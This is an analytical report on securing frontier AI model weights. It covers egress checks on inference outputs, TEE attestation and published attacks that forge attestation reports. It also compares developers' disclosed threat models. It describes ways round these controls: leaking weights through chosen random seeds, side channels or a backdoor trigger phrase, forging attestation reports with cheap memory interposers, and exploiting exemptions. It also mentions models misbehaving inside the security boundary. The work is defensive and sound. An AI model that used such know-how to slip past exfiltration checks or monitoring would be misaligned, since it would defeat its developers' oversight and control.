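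The other figure, daily traffic, probably has the wrong unit. The paper describes a 1-terabyte model and "1000Gb" of traffic a day, which normally means gigabits. A thousand gigabits is only 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the check and 1,600 with it. The paper's answers of about one day and more than 200 days require 1,000 gigabytes a day, which matches the 1 terabyte a day that the team uses elsewhere.

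Even at the lower false-positive rate, a large service would produce millions of false alarms a day, so the security team has to combine token scores by user, by machine or over time and look for a pattern. Rinberg and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of grouping open, because a thief could concentrate the leak in one account or spread it over thousands. Once a pattern appears, the developer can slow the account down, isolate the machine or hold back a reply and generate it again. The check also flags ordinary software bugs, which adds to the team's work but gives the developer a commercial reason to run it.

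The 200-fold slowdown was measured on ordinary prompts. An attacker who controls the prompts could look for ones that more often make several next tokens about equally likely, and the paper does not establish how much this would help. The experiments also left out speculative decoding, a common way to speed up serving, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any draft token that is likely enough, which would give an attacker more acceptable tokens to choose from.

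### What the check takes for granted

The method replaces the assumption that the inference server is uncompromised with several narrower ones. The first five rows below come from the paper's appendix on trust, and the last three from its threat model.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Support that the paper proposes or implies |
|---|---|---|
| The verification server runs its code correctly | An intruder there approves altered replies | Simple code on protected hardware; several servers under separate teams |
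| The logs record every message accurately, and nobody changes them | Data leaves in a reply that nobody checks | Signed logs whose digital fingerprints several systems store |
| The attacker cannot predict or influence which replies the server checks | The thief uses only the unchecked ones | Random selection inside protected hardware |
| The verification server is not itself a way out | The thief steals its copy of the weights instead | A very low cap that lets out little more than verdicts |
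| The random numbers are honest | The choice of seeds becomes a hidden message | A trusted generator, fixed settings and a limit on retries |
| There are no side channels | Data leaves through timing, power use or similar traces | Replies at a steady pace and with padded lengths |
| The attacker has no unrestricted physical access | The thief carries the storage away | None; this is a matter for site security |
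| Every reply answers a request | Unrequested messages carry data out | A gateway that blocks them |

The paper's threat model allows outside attackers to choose the random seed and the sampling settings, but its appendix requires that they cannot. The appendix is the safer guide because Rinberg and colleagues warn there that the guarantees weaken sharply if an attacker can steer the randomness. They also advise developers not to let users set seeds. A developer that lets customers do so would have to remove the feature or accept a weaker check.

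Excluding side channels leaves a large gap. The check examines only which tokens leave the server, so an intruder there could leak information through their timing. Sending replies at a steady pace closes much of that route but slows the service.

An intruder who can take over one server may be able to take over the other in the same way. If a single release system supplies both, one malicious update can make one server alter the replies and the other approve them. Rinberg and colleagues suggest using separate hardware and software for verification. If that costs too much, they propose using a version of the code from before the attacker got in. This second option works only if the developer knows when the break-in happened, which it won't if the intruder went undetected.

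Verification also cannot detect a leak that is part of the model's normal behaviour. If someone had trained the model to reveal its weights in response to a certain phrase, the verification server would produce the same reply, and the check would pass.

The cap and the check protect the weights because the weights are large, so they do little to protect a small secret such as an encryption key. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a poorly guarded system and then needs only the key. A typical key is 256 bits long and would leave through the invented company's gateway in less than a millisecond. Even at the strict limit of 0.02 bits per token, it would fit into about 26 replies of 500 tokens each. A developer therefore has to guard its encrypted copies almost as carefully as the readable ones, and keep the key where an intruder on the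 server cannot read it.

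## What does hardware attestation prove, and what does it assume?

Confidential computing is one way to protect the key, and the weights it unlocks, from an intruder who already controls the server. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read. The hardware signs the attestation reports and disables debugging tools inside the TEE, since an administrator could otherwise use them to watch the program run. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines this way, while Intel's SGX protects single programs.

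### Users' data and weights

The same hardware can protect both users' data and model weights, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the two as independent. To protect users' data, the user's device checks the attestation report before sending a prompt, because the user may not trust the developer or the cloud provider. To protect weights, the developer's key server checks the report, because the developer may not trust the provider and an attacker may have broken into the host machine.

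A service can protect the weights without protecting users' prompts, or the reverse. If the provider decrypts each prompt at its front end and passes it into the TEE, the provider can read everything users write but cannot read the weights. A service could also encrypt prompts all the way into the TEE and keep a readable copy of the weights on an ordinary disk. When a company announces "private" AI processing, it is usually promising to protect prompts.

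### How a server gets the key

In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The developer builds the loader and computes its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program. The key server keeps a list of approved measurements.
2. The developer encrypts the weights with one key, then encrypts that key with a second one that never leaves the key server.
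3. When the inference server starts, its hardware measures the software as it loads, beginning with the low-level start-up code.
4. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the public key.
5. The key server checks that the signature traces back to the hardware's maker and that the measurements are on its list.
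6. It recovers the key to the weights, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back. Only the holder of the private half can open it.
7. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

An accelerator also needs an attestation report. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how, on servers with Blackwell accelerators, the verifier checks an Intel TDX report and an NVIDIA report together. The accelerator releases the keys for its encrypted session only after both reports pass.

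A valid attestation report is good evidence only that a chip with a key certified by its maker measured this software when it started. The report is still accurate if an attacker exploits a bug in the loader an hour later. It also gives no information about where the chip is or who has access to it.

### The 2025 design paper

Pattern Labs' paper with Anthropic divides a confidential inference system into three components: the inference service, the procedure that encrypts and stores the model, and the environment where engineers build the loader. Pattern Labs is now Irregular, the testing firm whose environment contained the open path in Anthropic's evaluations.

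The loader is a general program that can run many different models and contains no secrets, so the developer can show its source code to everyone involved. They still need to know that the compiled program matches the source. The strongest method is a reproducible build, in which two parties compile the same code separately and check that they get identical files. Otherwise, they can analyse the compiled program directly or use one that a third party has already checked.

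The paper suggests three places to run the key server. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but an attacker with the developer's administrator account can edit its policy. Running the key server on the developer's own machine avoids that risk, but the developer then has to write the code that checks attestation reports, and a mistake could let a false report through. The key server can also run inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves it. RAND effectively requires this for SL4 and SL5, but some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key server would have to run without ever restarting. In all three cases, the developer can keep the key server offline except when a server needs to load a model.

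Engineers can bring accelerators inside the protected boundary in two ways. An accelerator with its own TEE can either receive the encrypted weights directly, so the main processor only passes along data it cannot read, or share an encrypted channel with a second TEE on the processor. Engineers attach an accelerator without a TEE to the processor's TEE by blocking all other access to the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second approach is not fully secure, because the data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

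In the threat model, the attacker fully controls every machine and network outside the TEE, including the TEE's host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate two kinds of risk. Systemic risks come with the components a developer buys, such as a flaw in the processor, a stolen signing key or a backdoor planted at the vendor. Introduced risks come from the developer's own work, such as a TEE left in debug mode, a key policy that admits too many machines, or an old loader with a known flaw that someone forgot to remove from the approved list.

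The developer can fix introduced risks through reviews and testing. With systemic risks, it mostly has to wait for the vendor's patch and install it quickly, although RAND recommends that developers at SL5 employ a team to look for unknown flaws. The paper also allows that some systemic risks may fall outside the threat model. This matters because attestation depends on at least five conditions that the developer cannot establish by itself:

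- The vendor's signing keys are still secret.
- The firmware that measures the software and isolates memory works correctly.
- The approved software does not itself leak the weights.
- Nobody has tampered with the machine physically.
- The machine that produced the report is the one at the other end of the connection.

### Forging a report with software alone

In AMD's SEV-SNP, each chip derives the key that signs its attestation reports from a secret seed. AMD wanted customers to be able to reject a chip running old, vulnerable firmware, even if an attacker had taken over that firmware. The chip therefore runs the seed through a one-way function many times before giving the result to the firmware, with fewer rounds for newer versions. In simplified form, version 10 receives the result of 245 rounds and version 11 the result of 244. Newer firmware can run the extra rounds to compute what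 older firmware would have received, but older firmware cannot reverse the function, so it cannot sign as a newer version.

All of this depends on the original seed. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the seed from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They needed full control of the host, which SEV-SNP's threat model assumes the attacker has. With the seed, an attacker can forge a valid report for any firmware version.

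AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action, because the attack begins by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. This reply is weak because AMD's remedy for that flaw was to let customers check the firmware version in the report, and Shen and Qin showed that an attacker can forge the version. The original flaw is in code that AMD cannot change after manufacture. A developer should probably not release keys to Milan processors unless it has other reasons to trust the particular machine.

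The firmware has failed as well. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious host could stop the chip from setting up its memory protections while the chip still reported success. The host could then read the protected memory or forge attestation reports. The attack worked every time on the Zen 5 processors the researchers tested, and AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of processors. In September, *Mior* (2026) achieved the same two results by misdirecting Infinity Fabric, the chip's internal network, in a different way.

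Confidential computing is meant to stop these attacks. Firmware updates help against flaws like Fabricked, but only if the key server rejects attestation reports from machines that have not installed them. After the researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, developers relying on SEV-SNP had no way to know that the assumption was false until the public disclosure.

### Attested to the wrong machine

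A genuine attestation report can come from a different computer than the one receiving the client's data. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines an attestation report with an encrypted connection. An attacker could silently divert a connection so that the client checked a legitimate server but encrypted its data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

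The key exchange described above is less exposed because the signed report contains the public key and the private key should never leave the TEE. It still fails if an attacker can extract the private key or forge the report.

### What the SL5 draft asks of accelerators

Attestation cannot rule out a bug that makes approved software leak the weights. An accelerator may also be vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which a host that controls the choice and order of operations combines individually harmless ones into a leak. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of weights and another might write data to memory that the host can read.

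Thiergart and colleagues say current products lack a way to prevent this. They see promise in two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept only an approved sequence of operations, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them can leak data. The second doesn't need the vendor's help but may complicate the software.

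The draft SL5 Standard also sets requirements for the accelerator itself, which should protect the weights even if the host is hostile:

- It has its own identity key, set during manufacture, and its own protected storage for keys.
- It decides which memory the host can reach. It must shut the host out before decrypting anything, and finish encrypting the results before letting the host back in.
- It authenticates other accelerators directly, without relying on the host, and encrypts everything it sends them.
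- It runs only signed code, down to the individual operations that make up a model.
- It resists tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including its computing cores and memory.

Current accelerators fall short of what the draft calls for, which is that the accelerator control its own memory isolation and code verification. Thiergart and colleagues give the example of Blackwell, which depends on a TEE in the main processor for both. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) also says that NVIDIA's confidential accelerators need a processor TEE for attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as protected on the processor, the accelerator and the links between them. Both descriptions can be accurate, but the protection depends on the processor's TEE, so an attack on an Intel or AMD processor can defeat the protection of weights on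 an NVIDIA chip.

Such features take years to design into a chip, so Thiergart and colleagues urge developers to approach vendors while the architecture can still change. They do not settle whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

Since 2025, researchers have published four attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its slot. All four exploit shortcuts in how server processors encrypt memory. As *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains, the same data written to the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The processor also cannot tell whether the data it reads back is current, because old data decrypts correctly too. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers avoided the first weakness. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto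 and colleagues, 2026) attributes the change in server processors to a wish to protect far more memory, up to a terabyte instead of 512 megabytes.

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) covers the two earliest attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, and puts the cost of their interposers at $50 to $1,000. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, gives its cost as under 50 euros. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) present the most recent attack in *DDRop*.

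| Attack | What it broke | Access it needed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Secrecy of Intel SGX memory, including the keys that sign reports | Direct access to the memory slots | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX memory, which the attacker could read and change | Limited access to the motherboard | Under 50 euros |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel SGX and TDX signing keys; a signing key inside an AMD SEV-SNP machine; NVIDIA attestation | Access to one memory slot, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 |
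| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel TDX memory and reports; a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP | One brief visit, plus control of the host software | $159 |

WireTap and Battering RAM worked on DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail and DDRop work on its successor, DDR5. According to Chuang and colleagues, earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000. RAND's lowest class of attacker could now afford DDRop's parts, though few amateurs would have the skill to use them. Physical access is therefore the main obstacle, and the attacker need not have it for long. Accounts of TEE.fail differ on the time needed, giving either three minutes or about 15. DDRop's interposer takes minutes to install, and the attacker can do everything after that through software.

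TEE.fail shows why the accelerator's dependence on the processor matters. Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel key to present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They also ran an unprotected front end for a language model, and it passed the checks. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that a forged Intel report with nonsensical measurements received Intel's highest trust rating.

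None of these demonstrations stole a frontier model's weights, but a forged report could unlock them. Suppose the invented company's key server accepts any genuine Intel processor running the approved loader. A thief could buy an Intel processor, extract its signing key at home, and use that key to sign a false report containing the loader's measurement. If the thief also had a copy of the encrypted weights and could reach the key server, the server would send the decryption key. Guards at the company's data centre would not prevent this, because the thief would not need to go there.

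The company can prevent this by accepting reports only from processors in its own inventory. A thief would then have to tamper with one of the company's own machines. Chuang and colleagues recommend listing individual processors or verifying that a machine is in a secure location, and they say several deployments are adopting these checks.

### When is "out of scope" a fair answer?

Intel and AMD have treated these attacks as outside the scope of their protections. Intel said that its memory encryption does not protect against WireTap and Battering RAM, consistent with the limits it had stated in 2021, and that it did not plan to assign them an official vulnerability number. It kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.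 Both companies also said DDRop was out of scope, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

Repairs would be difficult. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. For newer processors, Intel suggests a stronger integrity mode as extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM. That mode would stop an attacker from using DDRop to tamper with another customer's virtual machine, but the attacker could still use it to forge the attestation report of their own virtual machine.

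Schneier (2025) objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand. De Meulemeester and colleagues similarly argue that vendors present confidential computing as protection even from the cloud provider, which owns the machines. Intel answers that customers should understand how the platforms they trust are physically protected. Which side is right depends on who has physical possession of the machine.

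The vendors' reply is reasonable if a developer owns its data centre, guards it well and keeps a list of its processors. The TEE then only has to stop remote intruders, since the data centre's physical security has to stop everyone else. *TEE Anchor* also describes guarded data centres as more resistant to these attacks, because someone has to install the device by hand.

This reply is weaker for a developer that rents its servers. The developer has to rely on the provider's guards, however good they are, so it is no longer true that "even the provider cannot read it." De Meulemeester and colleagues describe threats from technicians with access to the racks, interposers planted during shipping, and governments that compel access. A contract with the provider does little to protect against the last two.

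Pattern Labs and Anthropic list running weights on a customer's own premises as one use of confidential computing. In that case, the reply gives the developer almost no protection, because the customer can keep the machine for as long as they like and the developer has no guards there. A developer should not put weights there if it could not accept their theft.

Excluding physical attacks is also a problem at the highest security levels. RAND calls for a TEE that protects against physical attack at SL4 and SL5, but Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models leave such attacks out. A developer aiming for those levels has to provide the protection another way. The SL5 draft relies partly on building security, requiring at least two cleared people to be present at all times and staff to escort everyone else.

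Chips can be made harder to tamper with. AMD has announced a family of adaptive chips with a second layer of silicon that senses tampering and stops the chip from starting, according to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*. However, these are not the accelerators that serve large models, samples are not due until the second half of 2027, and AMD says the chips are not tamper-proof.

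### Services that let outsiders inspect the software

Apple, Google and Meta each run a service that uses attestation to protect users' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too large for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple publishes the software images its servers run, and a user's device sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in a public log. Google makes similar promises for Private AI Compute, as does Meta for Private Processing, which powers AI features in WhatsApp. Apple designs its own processors, so its users depend on one company for both the hardware and the service, while Meta's users depend on Meta and on the keys and firmware of the vendors whose protected processors it uses.

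Publishing the approved software mainly helps researchers check it for leaks, such as code that stores prompts or sends them elsewhere. A public log also makes it harder for the company to send one user's requests to a different program. Neither inspecting the code nor checking the log reveals a stolen signing key or an interposer in a memory slot.

Outside researchers have tested some of the other assumptions. SC Media lists Meta's Private Processing among the systems affected by the diversion attacks, which challenge the assumption that the user's data reaches the machine that produced the report. TEE.fail challenges the assumptions about signing keys and physical tampering, though Chuang and colleagues demonstrated it on other services. The accelerator is harder for outsiders to examine than published server software. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) had to piece together how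 NVIDIA's confidential mode works to give later researchers a basis for testing it.

All of this concerns users' data more than weights. These services are designed to convince users that the company cannot read their requests. The company usually owns the weights and can keep copies elsewhere, so even a flawless review of the service would not reveal how many copies exist or who can open them.

A developer could still use the method because the loader contains no secrets. It could publish the loader's source code, a reproducible build and the key server's list of approved measurements, so that outsiders could check which programs can receive the key. A public log of changes to the list would also reveal that an intruder had added an altered loader, but possibly only after the weights had been stolen. The key server could refuse any program that had been in the log for less than a day, to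 give people time to object.

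## Do frontier developers state their assumptions?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) have all published documents about the dangers of their most capable models, and each includes something on protecting weights. The companies list their controls fairly freely but write much less about what those controls depend on. Outsiders could check one of a developer's assumptions if it published the list of programs that can receive its decryption key. For most of the other assumptions, outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to write about its own defences.

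### Seven developers compared

Anthropic has written the most, with a report on its safeguards in May 2025 and broader Risk Reports in February and August 2026. The other six developers each have a framework that sets out how dangerous a model must become before the company adds protection. The frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework, Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework.

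In the table, a company "states" its position if it writes plainly whether its protection depends on the condition or, for attackers, which ones it does not try to stop. It "implies" a position if a reader can infer it from a goal or a control. It "redacts" its position if it has visibly removed relevant text, and "omits" it if it gives readers no basis for inferring one.

| Developer and document | Attackers out of scope | Trust in cloud providers | Trusted links | Protected control plane | No existing compromise |
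|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Reports (February and August 2026) and ASL-3 report (May 2025) | States | Implies | Implies | Implies; redacts some caveats | States, as an aim |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Omits | Omits | Implies | Implies | Implies |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Implies | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
| Meta, version 1.1 (February 2025) | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |
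| Microsoft (February 2025) | Implies | Omits | Omits | Implies | Implies |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Omits | States | Implies | Implies | Omits |
| SpaceX (xAI) (August 2025) | Implies | Omits | Omits | Omits | Omits |

The six frameworks date from 2025, and any of their marks could change with a later edition. The marks reflect only what each company discloses, so a company with five omissions may still protect its weights well.

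### Anthropic's claim in May 2025

Anthropic ranks its protections by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale from its Responsible Scaling Policy that is separate from RAND's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3. Anthropic had not established that the model needed this level, but could not rule it out.

Anthropic claims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers include hacktivists, organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate espionage teams and employees without access to the systems that process weights. State agencies are included when they use broad techniques, such as a general phishing campaign, but not when they design an attack specifically for Anthropic.

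Anthropic's policy left out the strongest attackers on the ground that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. ASL-3 addressed the danger that a model might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A state with its own weapons laboratories would gain little from that help. The argument is reasonable for that danger, but a state might want the model for hacking, or might let its stolen copy leak to the groups Anthropic was worried about.

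The report covers six methods of attack, from stealing laptops to the final step of copying data. It classes an attack on a cloud provider as a supply chain attack. It also requires outside companies that host the models to have equivalent controls, including reviewed code, audit logs and protection against their own insiders. Anthropic therefore relies on its providers' controls, although it never states this as an assumption.

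Anthropic is more explicit about intruders who are already inside its systems. It described its egress limits as preliminary and hoped to lower them until stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. Until then, the protection depended at least partly on no attacker having gained that much access. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, so an outsider can't calculate how long a theft would take. It reported that building the limits had an early benefit because its engineers had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which gives some support to the assumption that the company knows every path out.

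Anthropic counted more than 100 new controls. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next tasks, so some people or systems were exempt from some of them. The number of exemptions and the controls they apply to matter, because one forgotten exception to a two-person rule could let an attacker get around it by compromising a single account.

### What changed in the Risk Reports

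In February 2026 Anthropic excluded nearly the same attackers as in 2025: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to exploit unknown flaws, and sophisticated insiders. In 2025 it had argued that these attackers had little to gain. This time it wrote that defending against sophisticated insiders and such state attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". This admission that Anthropic could not promise to stop them is much more useful than the earlier argument to someone deciding how far to rely on its protection.

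The February report describes ten notable controls:

1. limits on outbound bandwidth
2. a second employee's approval for access to weights
3. a list of the only programs that may run on employees' devices
4. hardware keys for logging in
5. a list of approved devices
6. restrictions on where anyone can store weights in the cloud
7. hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
8. separation between networks of different sensitivity
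9. central monitoring
10. rejection of privileged commands from unapproved networks

Most of these controls depend on assumptions that Anthropic does not state. The storage restrictions use the cloud's policy tools, so they depend on the security of the accounts that can edit those policies. Separating networks helps only if the equipment between them enforces the separation. The rules on logins, devices and approved networks depend on employees' laptops being free of malware.

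Anthropic had also become more modest in its claims about bandwidth limits. In its 2025 report, it anticipated a limit that would hold after a serious break-in, while in the February report it claimed only that the limits make copying several terabytes slower and easier to detect. It also stopped defining each ASL by a list of required controls, which it had found "overly rigid". Companies need room to replace outdated measures, but outsiders now have to argue about whether Anthropic has met a general goal, when they could once have asked whether it had met a particular requirement.

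Two months later, in a report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk for that model, but said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones.

The second Risk Report came out on 14 August 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's staff heavily use Model 2, which is unreleased. A thief might well want its weights more than those of a model on sale, so the security claims have to cover machines that no customer uses.

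ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic kept the same ten controls and again excluded sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks, adding that no frontier developer currently meets that bar. It redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. If every combination of six were equally likely, there would be only a 13 percent chance (4/10 × 3/9) that both the bandwidth limit and the two-person rule were free of caveats. The real chance is probably lower, because Anthropic had already redacted text about the two-person rule in February. Some of the caveats may be trivial. But a reader can't take the public description of any one control as complete.

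The August report also gives three reasons to expect theft to become harder to prevent. First, Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security is at different stages of maturity. This is about as close as Anthropic comes to stating its assumption about cloud providers. Second, the report says that motivated attackers, helped by better models, are improving faster than defences. Third, as Anthropic makes its models harder to misuse or imitate through the public service, stealing the weights becomes comparatively more attractive.

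### Restricted clusters and a delayed model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January. It plans to use the extra time to protect weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei said that no security incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

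Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has also set up highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The clusters are meant to make weights and research secrets harder to steal, and the company plans to move more of its research into similar environments. It is also replacing outside software with its own, written partly by Claude, and says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. Using its own software reduces Anthropic's need to trust suppliers, but it must then trust code that fewer outsiders will have examined.

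Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work starting in April. The new clusters and the default block on outbound traffic suggest that the company is taking the idea of a guarded environment further than it did in 2025, when air-gapped networks were only a possibility for later.

The announcement does not specify which attackers the clusters should stop, who owns the machines, or what connections remain, and a reader would need these details to judge the clusters. "Running" a model could mean serving the public or only Anthropic's researchers. The difference matters because in February the company was selling its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. If it keeps one copy of a model in a restricted cluster and others in ordinary data centres, a thief can target the others instead.

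Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It also notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public, and gave protection against weight theft as the reason. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, so the filing is better evidence that the delay is real than an essay by the chief executive, but it is not evidence that the clusters work.

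### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Under its threat model, Anthropic promises to protect its model weights from corporate espionage teams but not from sophisticated insiders, and it keeps many of those weights in other companies' buildings. In November 2025 Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. An executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could order a corporate espionage team to steal Claude's weights and give the team physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team with unlimited access could extract the weights without too much difficulty. The policy covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for those three companies, so Anthropic would have to be protected against their teams too.

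Whether this is a breach depends on who counts as an "insider". The policy defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access, or can request temporary access, "to systems that process model weights".

On the broad reading, an insider is anyone with that access, whoever employs them. A cloud provider's executives would then be sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic had excluded in an update on 14 May 2025. An Anthropic employee defended this reading in the discussion, citing a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The employee argued that people with authorised access are a natural category because they are hard to defend against wherever they work. The employee also saw little added danger from cloud companies at that stage, when the main concern was individual terrorists and small groups.

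On the narrow reading, insiders are people who work for Anthropic. The policy refers to "internal employees" in its list of attackers and deals with outside hosts under a separate heading. Habryka estimated that the broad reading would expand the excluded group from 50–100 people to about 2,000–3,000. He had consulted five to fifteen people, many with some security background, and was confident that the broad reading was unusual. He estimated about a 75 percent chance that an agreed neutral judge would side with him.

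The Anthropic employee then explained that they had associated "sophisticated insiders" with authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy referred to systems instead. On that reading, partner staff who had access to the machines but no authority over the weights would be in scope after all. The employee had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against such staff, but did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls. Separately, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, wrote that ASL-3 protections covered every cloud deployment without exception, and that he could not discuss particular partnerships.

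This clarification makes Anthropic's promise stronger and harder to keep, because its providers' machines must now resist people with physical access to them. One commenter cited Amazon's Nitro System and NCC Group's review of it as evidence of such resistance. But the review did not show that a server could withstand someone with tools and time. The existence of cheap memory interposers gives some support to Habryka's view of physical access, though a team would still have to get past guards, cameras and colleagues.

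The two sides also disagreed about whether any cloud company would attempt such a theft. Habryka guessed there was a 6 percent chance that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider it worth the risk within a year. A critic put the chance of a cloud company having an espionage team that attacks its own US customers at about zero, because this would be a felony and could ruin the company. The critic is probably right that an attempt was unlikely, but the policy promised protection from a class of attackers, whatever their motives. Anthropic could have stated whether it was assuming a low chance of attack or a strong defence, which are different assumptions.

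Another commenter raised a problem that arises on both readings. Outside criminals commonly hijack an employee's account and use that person's access. If a company can't defend against insiders with access to the weights, it may not be able to defend against a criminal group that hijacks one of their accounts, even though the group is in scope. The two-person rule helps unless the group can hijack two employees' accounts.

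The Anthropic employee said they would push for clearer wording. The February 2026 Risk Report, published about three months later, still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights and does not specify whose employees they are. The narrow reading fits the policy's list of attackers better, but the broad reading fits the definition. Anthropic could clarify which it means by adding a sentence.

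### OpenAI's standard without a named attacker

OpenAI's framework bases its security requirements on how dangerous a model is. A model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. High models need security controls that meet a High standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not defined a Critical standard and had committed to halting development of any Critical model until it did.

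This rule makes clear when to act but not whom the protection should stop. "High" describes the model, so a reader can't tell whether the corresponding security would defeat a lone criminal, a crime syndicate or a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI lists what it calls illustrative practices, including threat modelling, layers of defence, tightly restricted access, round-the-clock monitoring and independent audits. It presumably names the attackers in an internal threat model, which its framework does not reproduce.

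OpenAI also lists zero trust, which implies that it doesn't treat its internal network as safe. Its use of layered controls implies that it expects some of them to fail. But OpenAI doesn't say how much protection would remain if an intruder took over an inference server, or which systems have to stay secure for the rest to work.

A June 2024 post about OpenAI's research computers is more concrete. Access to stored weights needed approval from several people, storage used private connections to limit its exposure to the internet, and outbound traffic could go only to listed destinations. The system ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud and used Microsoft's identity service, so OpenAI depended on its provider for part of the control plane. The post mentions these services but doesn't discuss what an attacker who controlled them could do. It also concerns research systems, whereas a public service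 would need many more connections.

Fortune reported that, after the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI introduced tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour by a model. The tools pause the model automatically if staff can't resolve the alert in that time. This is a sensible response to a model that misbehaves inside the boundary, but it would help less against a thief, who could copy out a terabyte of weights in 30 minutes unless a bandwidth limit prevented it. OpenAI has published no figure for such a limit.

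### Google DeepMind's borrowed scale

Google DeepMind indirectly indicates which attackers it assumes by recommending a RAND security level for each dangerous capability. It recommends SL2 for a model that could substantially help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks with mass casualties or severe damage. It recommends SL3 for a model that greatly accelerates AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate it.

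RAND's definitions include crime syndicates only from SL3 up, so Google DeepMind's recommended protection for a model that could help with a biological attack does not cover them. Anthropic includes organised criminals among the attackers to protect against for a similar danger. On paper, Google DeepMind recommends less protection, though Google's actual security may well exceed the recommendation.

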